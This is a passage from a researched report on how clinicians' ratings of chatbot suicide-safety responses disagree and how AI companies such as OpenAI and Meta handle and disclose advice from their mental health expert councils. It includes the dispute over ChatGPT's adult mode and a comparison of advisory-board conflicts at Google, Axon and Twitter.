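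Low agreement is common in psychiatry even when clinicians meet the patient. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual in which kappa for major depression was 0.28. Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 responses that offered emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing but 0.40 for endorsing, and with so few responses the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

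### What a structured rubric changes

VERA-MH tests how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Clinicians and engineers at Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed it. One program plays a distressed user in a conversation with the chatbot, and a second scores the conversation using a rubric that defines good and bad responses. To check these scores, the developers had clinicians rate the same conversations.

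*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports a first attempt in which 15 clinicians rated 75 conversations. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57 per cent of the time. They agreed least on whether the chatbot had taken appropriate action. The developers blamed limited training and response options that were hard to tell apart.

After the pilot, the researchers rewrote the rubric and trained the raters more thoroughly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works with more than two raters, was 0.77. Pairs of clinicians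 gave the same rating about 83 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent in the pilot.

Because the developers changed the rubric and the training together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and may have shared its habits and rules about risk. The researchers were employees with shares in the company, so a repeat with outside clinicians would be more convincing.

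Some sharp disagreements remained. Most often, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another saw a high potential for harm, as in about 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs. A single serious fault determines the whole rating, so two clinicians can agree about nearly everything in a conversation and still give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

A rubric can also raise agreement by giving raters an easier question to answer. Reese and colleagues worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria for responses to people with psychosis. Two raters without clinical training then applied them to 64 responses and reached a kappa of 0.80. They could agree this closely because the clinicians had already made most of the difficult judgements in helping to write the criteria.

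Those judgements are open to dispute. The criteria count it as a fault if a chatbot challenges a delusion, gives any advice beyond a referral, or encourages the user to keep talking. OpenAI's published example of a good reply, to the user who feared the aircraft, would probably fail on all three counts because it contradicts the belief, suggests breathing exercises and ends by asking what feels most frightening. Reese and colleagues themselves cite guidelines that encourage clinicians to help patients re-examine such beliefs, though what helps in a clinic may not be safe when a chatbot does it. Even perfect agreement between raters that the reply breaks the rules would not show that the rules are right.

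**Agreement in studies of chatbot responses**

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues | 15 clinicians, at least three per conversation | 75 simulated conversations, early VERA-MH rubric | Same rating in 43% of pairs |
| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians, three per conversation | 90 simulated conversations, revised rubric | Alpha 0.77 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 360 responses on eight five-point scales | Intraclass correlation 0.087 to 0.295 |
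| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two per case | 29,511 cases, each a response and one criterion | No split in 77.5% of cases; kappa roughly 0.36 |
| Reese and colleagues | Two raters without clinical training | 64 responses on seven yes-or-no criteria | Kappa 0.80 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Two experts | 60 responses on three qualities | Kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |

The studies use different statistics, so the table doesn't rank the groups precisely. The two highest overall results come from studies with detailed or yes-or-no criteria, and the lowest comes from psychiatrists who scored broad qualities such as empathy. A company that reports high agreement should therefore also publish the rubric.

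### Why experts disagree

Belli and colleagues include a simulated conversation that could easily divide clinicians. A user who can't sleep tells the chatbot they have thought it would be easier not to be here. The chatbot suggests a crisis line, but the user replies that they have no plan and would be wasting the counsellors' time. One clinician might want the chatbot to urge the user to call, while another might want it to stop mentioning the crisis line and listen. A company needs to find out why they disagree before it decides who is right.

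Experts may disagree because they understood the instructions differently. If the rubric requires the chatbot to "guide the user to human care", one clinician may think a single mention of the crisis line is enough, while another expects the chatbot to respond to the user's reasons for refusing that care. The company can fix this by rewriting the rule and asking both clinicians to rate the response again.

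They may also have imagined different users. One may picture a tired adult who complains like this every winter, and the other a 15-year-old who attempted suicide last year. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said, "I might imagine a different person than you do". On HealthBench, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times higher when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference. But missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would not resolve most disputes.

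Adding the user's age and history to the test case would help the raters but might not help the chatbot, which often doesn't have that information in a real conversation. If two clinicians would agree once they knew whether the user had attempted suicide before, the chatbot's best response may be to ask the user about it.

If the clinicians still disagree after reading clear instructions and the same background information, they may belong to different schools of practice. A clinician who favours immediate referral may think a chatbot shouldn't keep talking to someone at risk when a trained person is available. One who favours continued listening may fear that a second mention of the crisis line will end the only conversation the user is willing to have. More training on the rubric could get both to give the same rating, but at least one of them would still think it was wrong.

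These causes can be hard to separate. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on the scale for how clearly a chatbot states its limits, and gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues see this as a difference in values that no adjustment to the rubric would resolve.

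The instructions probably contributed to the disagreement too. A score of 4 required a "clear role statement", but the scale didn't say whether a referral could count as one. A score of 2 covered responses that had no disclaimer and also strayed into diagnosis, which left no obvious score for a response that had no disclaimer but didn't diagnose. Clearer wording might have brought the scores closer together. But whoever wrote it would have had to decide whether a chatbot must keep reminding a distressed person that it is not a professional, the question the two psychiatrists disagreed on.

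### Ways to settle a disagreement

A majority vote is quick and protects the result from one careless rater. Bentley and colleagues used it for the 113 ratings, out of 450, on which their clinicians split two to one. Majority voting works less well when the profession itself is divided. Suppose 60 per cent of clinicians would keep listening to the sleepless user and 40 per cent would press for a call. A very large panel would almost always vote to listen, and the model would learn nothing from the 40 per cent. With random panels of three, about a third would vote to press for a call, and the model would learn from contradictory examples.

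Discussion can reveal that a rater missed a sentence or misread a rule. Reese and colleagues had their two raters review each disagreement together and agree on an answer. But a confident or senior colleague may win by persistence, and Jafari and colleagues warn that the results of long discussions can measure conformity. Raters should therefore write down their verdicts before they talk.

A senior adjudicator gives consistent answers and is easy to hold responsible, but that person's school of practice then decides every close case. Giving the psychologist on each panel this role might have changed little in the VERA-MH study, where the psychologist dissented in only seven of the 113 two-to-one splits and had to break a tie just once, when all three clinicians gave different ratings. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the results would have been very different depending on whether the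 first or the third psychiatrist was the adjudicator.

Averaging experts' scores can produce a rating that none of them gave. If one psychiatrist scores a response 4 for stating its limits and another scores it 2, the average is 3. On that scale, a 3 means the response has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist judged it that way.

A company can also accept several answers. It could pass both a response that urges the sleepless user to call and one that keeps listening, while failing any response that gives information about suicide methods or ignores immediate danger. This works best for disagreements between schools of thought, because clinicians only have to agree on the limits. The company still has to choose what the chatbot does by default, and if it accepts too many answers, poor ones will pass the test.

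Jafari and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as a warning that should lead to human review or more conservative behaviour. Human review makes sense, but clinicians may disagree about which behaviour is conservative. A quick referral looks cautious to someone who fears missing an emergency, but risky to someone who fears that the user will leave. The researchers also note that ending supportive conversations too readily may do the most harm to people with little access to professional care.

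How a company resolves a disagreement should depend on its cause. The company can rewrite unclear instructions and supply missing background before it asks for another vote. If experts still disagree because they belong to different schools of thought, the company is choosing a policy for everyone who uses the chatbot. The expert council should make that choice, because otherwise it would depend on which clinicians happened to rate the response.

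### Who chooses the rule, and what to keep

Whoever chooses the rule for settling disagreements has some influence over the result. With the pair of clinicians who each approve of 80 per cent of responses, 65 of the 200 responses (32.5 per cent) count as undesirable if one objection is enough, but only 15 (7.5 per cent) do if both clinicians have to object. The company could report either figure without changing any of the clinicians' verdicts. In its October post, OpenAI doesn't say how it counted responses on which its clinicians disagreed.

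The company should therefore choose the rule before anyone sees the ratings, and its council should have a chance to object. For a minority view to survive, the company also needs to keep more than the final label:

- each rater's verdict before any discussion, with their profession and usual approach to treatment
- a sentence explaining the verdict, including what the rater assumed about the user
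- the version of the instructions the raters used
- how the votes split, the rule that settled the matter, and who chose it
- what the minority expects to go wrong

Some of this is already normal in research. Bentley and colleagues published their simulated conversations and the clinicians' ratings, and Jafari and colleagues released their psychiatrists' scores. Companies could also publish simulated conversations and their experts' ratings, since these conversations contain no real user's words.

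If the company records what the minority expects to go wrong, it can check later whether those problems occurred. If the outvoted clinicians predicted that users would leave after a second mention of the crisis line, the company could count how many do. It might find that the clinicians were right, or that users stayed and some called the line.

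## When the company goes against its council

The members of OpenAI's expert council were reportedly united in objecting to the company's decision to allow sexually explicit conversations in ChatGPT, a plan usually called adult mode, even though clinicians often disagree with one another when rating chatbot responses. This dispute is the best documented clash between an AI company and its mental health advisers, but most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources.

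### From announcement to indefinite hold

OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025. A few hours later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, with a launch planned for December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not warned his employees, and the timing frustrated some of them. The council had first met, in person, the week before, so OpenAI could have asked its members about the plan then. It hasn't said whether it did.

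The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that council members had strong reservations about allowing X-rated talk, and that OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway (republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*). When the members met OpenAI representatives for an update in January, they were unanimous and furious. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

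By then OpenAI had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that a spokesperson told Axios the company wanted to focus on improvements that mattered to more users, such as gains in intelligence and personality, but still believed in "treating adults like adults". People inside the company expected to wait at least another month, according to Holod's *ChatGPT захотели сделать «эротичнее»* (2026), a Russian summary of the Journal's report.

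In late March, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments. When AFP asked for more detail, the company said it had "nothing further to add", according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot amid rising safety and reputational concerns* (2026).

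The plan still had no launch date in September, and ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotica remained in place, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. As far as public reports show, OpenAI had neither launched adult mode nor formally cancelled it by December 2026.

### What the council and the company argued

The council warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. These objections need different answers, because even a perfect age check that kept out all minors would do nothing for adults who become dependent.

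The evidence for the first objection was suggestive. Some people who had become attached to ChatGPT died by suicide, but that does not show that the chatbot caused their deaths or that erotica would lead to more. Still, OpenAI's own staff took the risk seriously. Internal documents that the Journal reviewed listed emotional overreliance, compulsive use, a drive towards more extreme content, and the crowding out of offline relationships.

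OpenAI mainly appealed to adults' freedom. Altman wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". Some employees worried that a ban on erotica relied on the same reasoning once used to ban LGBT content. Many adults read erotic fiction without harm, and a general ban restricts all of them in order to protect some.

OpenAI also described several safeguards. Adult mode would produce text but not erotic images, voice or video. The company trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need people in the real world. It also planned to monitor the mode's long-term effects, good and bad.

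Training the model in this way limits what the chatbot writes, but a user can still become attached to a companion that never asks for exclusivity. The training may also conflict with the product, because a user may want a character in a romantic story to say that nobody else matters, which is close to what the training discourages. Monitoring could show whether the mode causes harm, but only after people have used it. It would protect later users only if OpenAI decided in advance what result would make it withdraw the mode.

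OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Altman suggested that explicit content would increase growth and revenue. This is a reason to want someone without a stake in the revenue to judge the risks, though it doesn't make the argument about freedom wrong.

A narrower version might have met some of the objections. OpenAI could have required identity documents and excluded anyone whose recent conversations had triggered its suicide safeguards. Some members might still have opposed it, since a person can become dependent without mentioning suicide. It isn't clear from the available accounts whether the council discussed such a compromise.

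### How many minors could have got through

OpenAI's age prediction system estimates whether a user is under 18 from how the account is used. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. The sources also said that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults.

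That figure illustrates the upper end of the range and isn't a forecast of how many minors would have had sexual conversations. The error rate comes from one point in the system's development, and OpenAI may have reduced it since. Many misclassified teenagers would never have tried to use adult mode. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* reports that the mode was likely to require users to verify that they were over 18, so those who tried would probably have faced a second check. If one in ten of the 12 million had tried and that check had stopped nine in ten of them, about 120,000 would have got through.

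Even this smaller, hypothetical number is large enough to concern a child psychologist. The 12 per cent rate presumably describes minors in general, and it could be too low for teenagers who want access to erotica, since a 16-year-old might deliberately write like an adult or borrow a parent's account to get it.

Press reports describe the error rate differently. Business Today gives a rate of over 10 per cent, without specifying the direction of the errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes a rate of about 10 per cent as roughly one in ten users. Suppose a system checks 1,000 people, 100 of them under 18, and gets 100 wrong. It could let through anywhere from none of the minors, if every error was an adult taken for a teenager, to all of them, if every error was a teenager taken for an adult. A council therefore needs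 to see the two kinds of error separately.

As with Meta's self-harm detector, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so misclassifying fewer minors as adults would mean asking more adults to prove their age. Some adults had already complained that ChatGPT misclassified them as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide.

OpenAI responded that its system performs about as well as others in the industry and will never be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but the same error rate can be acceptable for hiding a violent story and unacceptable for allowing sexual conversations. Outsiders also can't check the current rate. In August 2026, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said OpenAI had not published how often the system mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. ChatGPT for Teens relies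 on age prediction to identify its users, so the council's concern about minors also applies to a product OpenAI has launched.

### What is known about the January meeting

The Journal attributed its account of the meeting to people familiar with the matter. They may know exactly what happened, but they may also have talked to the Journal because they wanted to stop the launch. OpenAI has published no minutes. The staff's list of risks is better supported, because the Journal's reporters saw the documents.

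It is also unclear how many members the word "unanimous" covers and exactly what they opposed. The council had eight members when OpenAI announced it, but the Journal's account of the meeting doesn't give the number who attended. The members may have opposed erotica in ChatGPT altogether, or only a launch before OpenAI had improved its age checks, and these positions would require very different responses from the company.

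The Decoder later wrote that the advisers "voted unanimously" against adult mode, but the Journal described them as unanimous without mentioning a vote. The Decoder also presented internal concerns and technical problems as OpenAI's own reasons for the March delay. In the Journal's report, OpenAI cited other priorities, and unnamed people described the concerns and technical problems.

It is tempting to connect adult mode with the disappearance of Johansen and Przybylski from OpenAI's list of members, but no public evidence does.

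### Why OpenAI put the plan on hold

The simplest explanation that favours the council is that its objections caused the delay. OpenAI's eventual reason for waiting, the need for research on emotional attachments, closely resembles the council's first objection. The company also put the plan on hold less than two weeks after the Journal published the members' views in mid-March.

But OpenAI already knew about the members' reservations when it told them it was going ahead, and in early March it still intended to launch the mode eventually. If the council changed the outcome, the publicity may have mattered more than what its members said in January. Malay Mail and Business Today, which both retell the Financial Times report, describe objections from employees and investors but don't mention the council.

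Those objections may have been enough without the council. Investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", The Next Web reports, citing the Financial Times. Engineers also struggled to make models produce explicit content after they had been trained to avoid it. When sexual material was used in training, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.

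OpenAI had already faced this problem in 2021, when it found that AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on its technology, sometimes turned mild sexual themes into much more intense ones. It removed the game from its platform and later that year banned erotica.

OpenAI was also cutting other products. In the same week, it announced that it was closing its video app Sora, and it was moving towards coding tools and other products for work. It was already dropping what its executives consider side projects, so it could have dropped another without a psychologist's objection. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, though this is its own interpretation.

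The council may also have strengthened the position of people inside OpenAI who already opposed the plan, since an employee can be more persuasive when eight outside specialists agree with her. Some employees had resisted similar ideas in 2024, before the council existed, because they thought the company was already struggling to protect users' mental health. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against adult mode and later lost her job. OpenAI says it dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, not her opposition. She denies the allegation.

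The technical and commercial explanation has the most support, because it accounts for both the timing and the wider retreat from side projects. The council probably strengthened the internal concerns somewhat, but nobody has published a memo or an executive's account confirming this. The claim that the council stopped adult mode by itself has the least support. Adult mode would count as a plan that changed after the council opposed it, by the measure of contested decisions described earlier, even though the council's advice may have made little difference.

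### Four earlier disputes

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council on AI ethics. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Within days, more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

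Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. It said the group couldn't work as intended in the current environment and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The experts had given no collective advice, so the case is little evidence of how Google would have treated it. But it shows how easily a company can close a council that has become inconvenient. The remaining members lost their seats because of a dispute between Google and its employees.

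Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police. In 2019 its AI ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. The board later spent more than a year considering a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and in spring 2022 it voted eight to four against it.

A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop school shootings. Board members had urged the company not to make the announcement, and the board publicly criticised the announcement the same day. Within days, nine members resigned and Axon paused the project. The company later set up a different advisory group.

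This is the clearest case of experts affecting a product, but Axon was also under pressure from the public. The idea of armed drones in schools drew wide criticism, and Axon would have faced some of it even if the whole board had stayed. The pause also left the company free to return to the idea.

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was a group of about 100 organisations and individuals who advised the company, without pay, on problems such as child exploitation, suicide and self-harm. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December, three members resigned and said publicly that users' safety and wellbeing were declining. In reply, Musk accused the council of failing for years to act on child exploitation, although its members could only advise.

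Four days later, Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting with company staff. The company said in the email that the council was not the best structure for getting outside advice. The resignations drew attention to the members' concerns but led to no known change in policy. The members who had stayed, perhaps hoping to raise the same concerns at the meeting, lost the chance.

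Lotte Rubæk, a Danish psychologist who treats people who injure themselves, spent more than three years in a group that advised Meta on suicide and self-harm. She wanted Meta to do more to remove images of self-harm from Instagram, because they could prompt vulnerable young people to hurt themselves. In March 2024 she left the group and told the Guardian that she did not believe Meta had genuinely listened to its experts.

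Meta responded that it had consulted such experts for years and that their feedback had helped it make progress. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have accepted some of the group's advice and rejected the part Rubæk considered most important. Outsiders can't check whether this happened because Meta did not publish the advice.

Later that year, the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar tested Instagram by sharing 85 posts about self-harm in a private network of fake accounts. Meta removed none of the posts within a month. The company said it had removed more than 12 million pieces of content about suicide and self-injury from Instagram in the first half of 2024, almost all before anyone reported them. The test supports Rubæk's complaint that serious gaps remained, though it was too small to show how much harmful content Meta misses overall.

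### A member's options

Members usually begin by objecting in private, which lets an executive change course without embarrassment and lets members discuss unreleased features in detail. Private objections did not stop OpenAI in January 2026 or Axon before its announcement, and they left Rubæk frustrated. But newspapers rarely report disputes that end well in private, so these cases make private objections look less effective than they are.

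A member can also ask for a recorded dissent. Axon's vote did not bind the company, but when the members objected publicly, they could say that they had voted eight to four against a more limited project. OpenAI's council apparently has nothing comparable. If its members had voted on a written question in January, later reports would not have had to rely on anonymous descriptions of their mood.

A vote also records the minority's view. Four members of Axon's board supported the police trial, but someone told only that "the board objected" would not know that. They may have had good reasons, such as believing that a drone with a Taser would sometimes replace an officer with a gun.

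Public criticism reaches people who are harder for the company to ignore, such as investors, customers and regulators. Axon's board criticised the company publicly while the product was still an idea, which made it easier for the company to back down. Twitter's departing council members criticised the direction of a new owner who showed little interest in keeping the council. Whoever told the Journal about OpenAI's meeting also made the members' objections public, but did so anonymously. That protected the source but left readers unable to ask exactly what the members had opposed.

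Members who resign lose their access to the company, so the value of resigning depends on what it disrupts or makes public. When nine members of Axon's advisory board resigned at once, the company lost most of the board in the middle of a controversy. Rubæk left alone, and Meta's advisory group continued without her. The public still learned from her departure that at least one specialist thought Meta was ignoring important advice.

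A member of a council like OpenAI's has reason to try these options in order, because each makes it harder to go back to the one before. She could object in the meeting, ask for a vote, and wait for a reply before saying anything in public. If the company plans to launch within days, she may have to skip some steps. She may also reasonably stay after losing an argument. A psychologist who resigned over adult mode in January, for example, would have had no say in how OpenAI designed its research on emotional attachment.

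### What the charter should settle beforehand

Once a dispute begins, the company and its advisers will each prefer the rules that help their side. The council's charter, which sets out its mandate and procedures, should therefore settle those rules when the company creates the council. The table lists some possible terms and the problems they would address.

**Terms for handling a dispute**

| What went wrong | A term that could help |
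|---|---|
| Altman announced erotica on the day OpenAI introduced its council | The company consults the council on listed subjects before announcing a plan |
| Outsiders can't tell who opposed adult mode or exactly what they opposed | Any member can request a vote on a written question, with the attendance and minority reasons on record |
| OpenAI told members it was going ahead despite their reservations | A named executive replies in writing, and the council can take the dispute to a committee of directors before launch |
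| An account of the meeting reached the press through unnamed people | Members may state their own position publicly after a fixed period |
| Axon's board considered a police trial, then the company proposed drones for schools | The company returns to the council if a product's purpose, users or main safeguards change |
| Twitter closed its council just before a meeting | The company gives 60 days' notice, holds a final meeting and lets members publish a closing statement |

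A company is most likely to resist the term that gives members the right to speak publicly. Executives may share less with the council if they expect every disagreement to appear in the press. A waiting period would reduce this problem. For example, members could speak publicly 14 days after the company receives their written objection, or as soon as the feature launches if that happens first. Their confidentiality terms would still apply.

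Consulting the council before an announcement is less disruptive than doing so afterward. Once a chief executive has promised a feature to millions of people, staff have to defend the promise as well as the product. OpenAI could have asked its council about erotica at the session in early October, then announced the plan a month later if it still wanted to. Since it was aiming for a December launch, it might have lost a few weeks.

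OpenAI has already written rules of this kind for other outsiders, but has published none for its expert council. In November 2026 it announced that four organisations, including the AI evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Assessors who test models need different terms from psychologists who attend meetings, but the company evidently accepts that it should plan for disagreement with outsiders.

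A charter should also cover plans that a company suspends, because the company can resume them with little notice. Before OpenAI revives adult mode, it could show the council its research design and agree in advance on which findings would rule out a launch, as researchers do in some clinical trials. One such finding might be that people who use the mode for three months spend markedly less time with friends than similar people who don't.

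## Publishing the advice and the company's reply

OpenAI's council objected to adult mode, but outsiders know this only because unnamed people told a newspaper. Without such accounts, outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish.

The table below compares what four companies disclose about the experts they consult. It draws on OpenAI's council page and later safety updates, Meta's announcements about its council and clinicians, Anthropic's account of its partnerships and its protocol on suicide and self-harm, and Google's April 2026 update. "Not found" means the information is not in these documents, though a company may have published it elsewhere.

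**What four companies publish about their experts, as of December 2026**

| Item | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Six current council members; some physicians | Some affiliations, but no council members' names | Partner organisations, but no individuals | Its own clinical director; no outside experts |
| How it chose them | Fields of expertise; earlier informal contact with many of them | From three existing advisory groups, plus new specialists in responsible AI | The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) convenes its own group | Not found |
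| Fees | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Meeting dates | First session only, in the week before 14 October 2025 | Not found; "regularly" | Not found | Not found |
| Questions asked | Broad topics and one example | One product, the topics tab for parents | Broad subjects only | One product, Gemini's crisis panel |
| Advice given | One summary, on parental controls | One lesson from its clinicians; none from the council | One general lesson from ThroughLine | Not found |
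| Company's reply | Not found, beyond a statement that feedback shaped the tone of alerts | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Membership changes | Not found, although two names have gone from the list | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The companies are more open about who advises them than about what the advisers said. Naming a professor reassures parents and carries little risk for the company, but publishing a recommendation can embarrass the company if it doesn't follow it.

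Even the advisers' names can be hard to find. In January 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said that many of the 260 physicians who had helped with ChatGPT Health had also worked on HealthBench. Becker's Hospital Review's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* (2026) used the HealthBench report to list 13 physicians who work for American health systems. A patient could look up these doctors' specialties but still wouldn't know which of them, if any, had advised OpenAI on suicidal users.

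### Has OpenAI shared what comes out of the council?

When OpenAI introduced the council, it promised to keep "sharing what comes out of this work". It said some early discussions were about what well-being consists of and how ChatGPT might contribute to it. OpenAI could easily have started by sharing a summary of the members' answers, since the subject involves no users' conversations and few commercial secrets.

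OpenAI mentioned the council in two later updates but did not report its advice. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was working closely with council members and its physicians on the trusted contact feature. When the feature launched in May, OpenAI described it as "informed by" both groups and quoted council member Munmun De Choudhury, who called it a step forward for human empowerment.

De Choudhury is endorsing the finished feature, and she may well believe what she says. Readers can't learn from her comment what she or her colleagues recommended. They might have wanted OpenAI to let users nominate two people instead of one, or to send the notification without waiting for a human reviewer. OpenAI also chose whom to quote, so her praise isn't evidence of what the other members thought.

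OpenAI has published experts' judgements in much more detail when they concern the chatbot's answers. The clearest case is MentalHealthBench, an open test that OpenAI built with more than 80 specialists. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* (2026), it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good answer, and a third reviewed the criteria. Each behaviour they describe is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. An outside psychiatrist can therefore find a criterion she disagrees with and dispute its weight.

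OpenAI has kept its promise if "what comes out of this work" means features that the council discussed. Most readers would probably expect the phrase to mean the council's advice, and by that standard OpenAI has largely failed to keep its promise, because it gave one example in the original announcement and nothing comparable in either of the later updates.

### How Meta answers its Oversight Board

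Meta accepts much more publicity from another group of outsiders, its Oversight Board. The board reviews the company's decisions about content on its social networks, such as Instagram's removal of a particular photograph. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out the board's ruling on that photograph unless doing so would break the law.

The board can also recommend a change to the rule behind the decision. Like advice from an expert council, these policy recommendations don't bind Meta. The difference is that the board publishes its recommendations with its reasons, and Meta has to respond in public, normally within 60 days. Meta can still refuse, but anyone can compare the recommendation with the refusal and decide which is more convincing.

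A company can publicly accept a recommendation in principle and then do very little, or reply that its existing practice already covers the point, so someone has to check months later what it has done. A high acceptance rate needs the same caution as any count of advice followed.

Meta has not announced a similar procedure for its AI Wellbeing Expert Council, so readers can't tell whether the members asked for more detail in the topics tab for parents, less detail, or a different feature.

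There is a reasonable argument for treating the two groups differently. The Oversight Board mostly deals with posts that users have already published and rules that anyone can read. The wellbeing council sees features months before their release, and it might lose that access if every comment became public immediately. That is a reason to delay publishing the council's comments. Once the topics tab has been released to parents, Meta has little commercial reason to keep its advisers' comments on it private.

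### What needs to stay confidential

Advice on an unreleased product needs to stay confidential only for a limited time. A company could publish the advice when the feature launches, or a year after the council's vote if it hasn't launched by then. Without the one-year deadline, a company could keep advice secret indefinitely by suspending a plan without cancelling it. OpenAI has suspended adult mode without cancelling it, though nothing suggests that it did so to hide the council's views.

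Users' conversations deserve much stronger protection. Removing the name from a conversation about a suicide attempt may not prevent a relative from recognising it, and the user never agreed to become an example. Advice rarely depends on printing a real conversation, and MentalHealthBench uses invented ones. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, released more than 50,000 simulated conversations with chatbots. It also released a dataset, designed to protect privacy, on how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

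A company shouldn't publish details that could help people hurt themselves or get around a safeguard, such as descriptions of suicide methods or a list of the phrases that trigger an alert to a parent. It can still publish the principle behind the alerts ("alert the parent even when the intent is unclear") and the share of alerts that turn out to be false, since neither would tell a teenager which phrases to avoid.

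Members' candour is harder to protect. A psychologist who expects to read her words in a newspaper may soften her criticism of a feature, or sharpen it to impress her colleagues. The FDA's advisers deliberate in open meetings, but a company council can get much of the benefit of openness by publishing its conclusions and votes without a transcript. Leaving out names gives limited protection in such a small group. If a council has one physician and publishes a lone dissent about medication, readers will probably guess who wrote it. Members should therefore see the wording before publication and choose whether to attach their names.

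Companies are less likely to mention another reason for secrecy, which is that written advice can become evidence against them. If a council warns in writing that a feature is dangerous, and a user of that feature later dies, the family's lawyers will want the warning. OpenAI already faces many lawsuits over users' deaths, so its lawyers may prefer unwritten advice. But a court may be able to order a company to hand over unpublished records, or require people who attended council meetings to answer questions. A written record can also help a company that took the warning seriously and can show what it changed.

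OpenAI has accepted terms elsewhere that deal with several of these problems. Apollo Research, one of the groups assessing its models from inside the company, plans to publish two reports. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes Apollo's summary of the conditions:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
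- Apollo can explain how the missing information affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the findings.

A wellbeing council could adopt the first two conditions almost unchanged. Suppose its members opposed a feature mainly because of an unpublished error rate. They could publish their objection and say that the company had asked them to leave out a figure that was their main reason for it. Readers could then ask for the missing figure.

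A company could fill most of the blanks in the table without revealing a product, a user or a private remark. It can publish its members' fees, how it chose them, the dates of meetings, any departures and the contract. Transluce released a template of the legal agreements it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for its mental health tests, and a disclosure about its independence and access. If these three companies can accept this openness for an organisation that publishes unfavourable results about them, they should be able to accept it for advisers they picked themselves.

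### What California's SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) makes some disclosure mandatory. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, the day before OpenAI introduced its council. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

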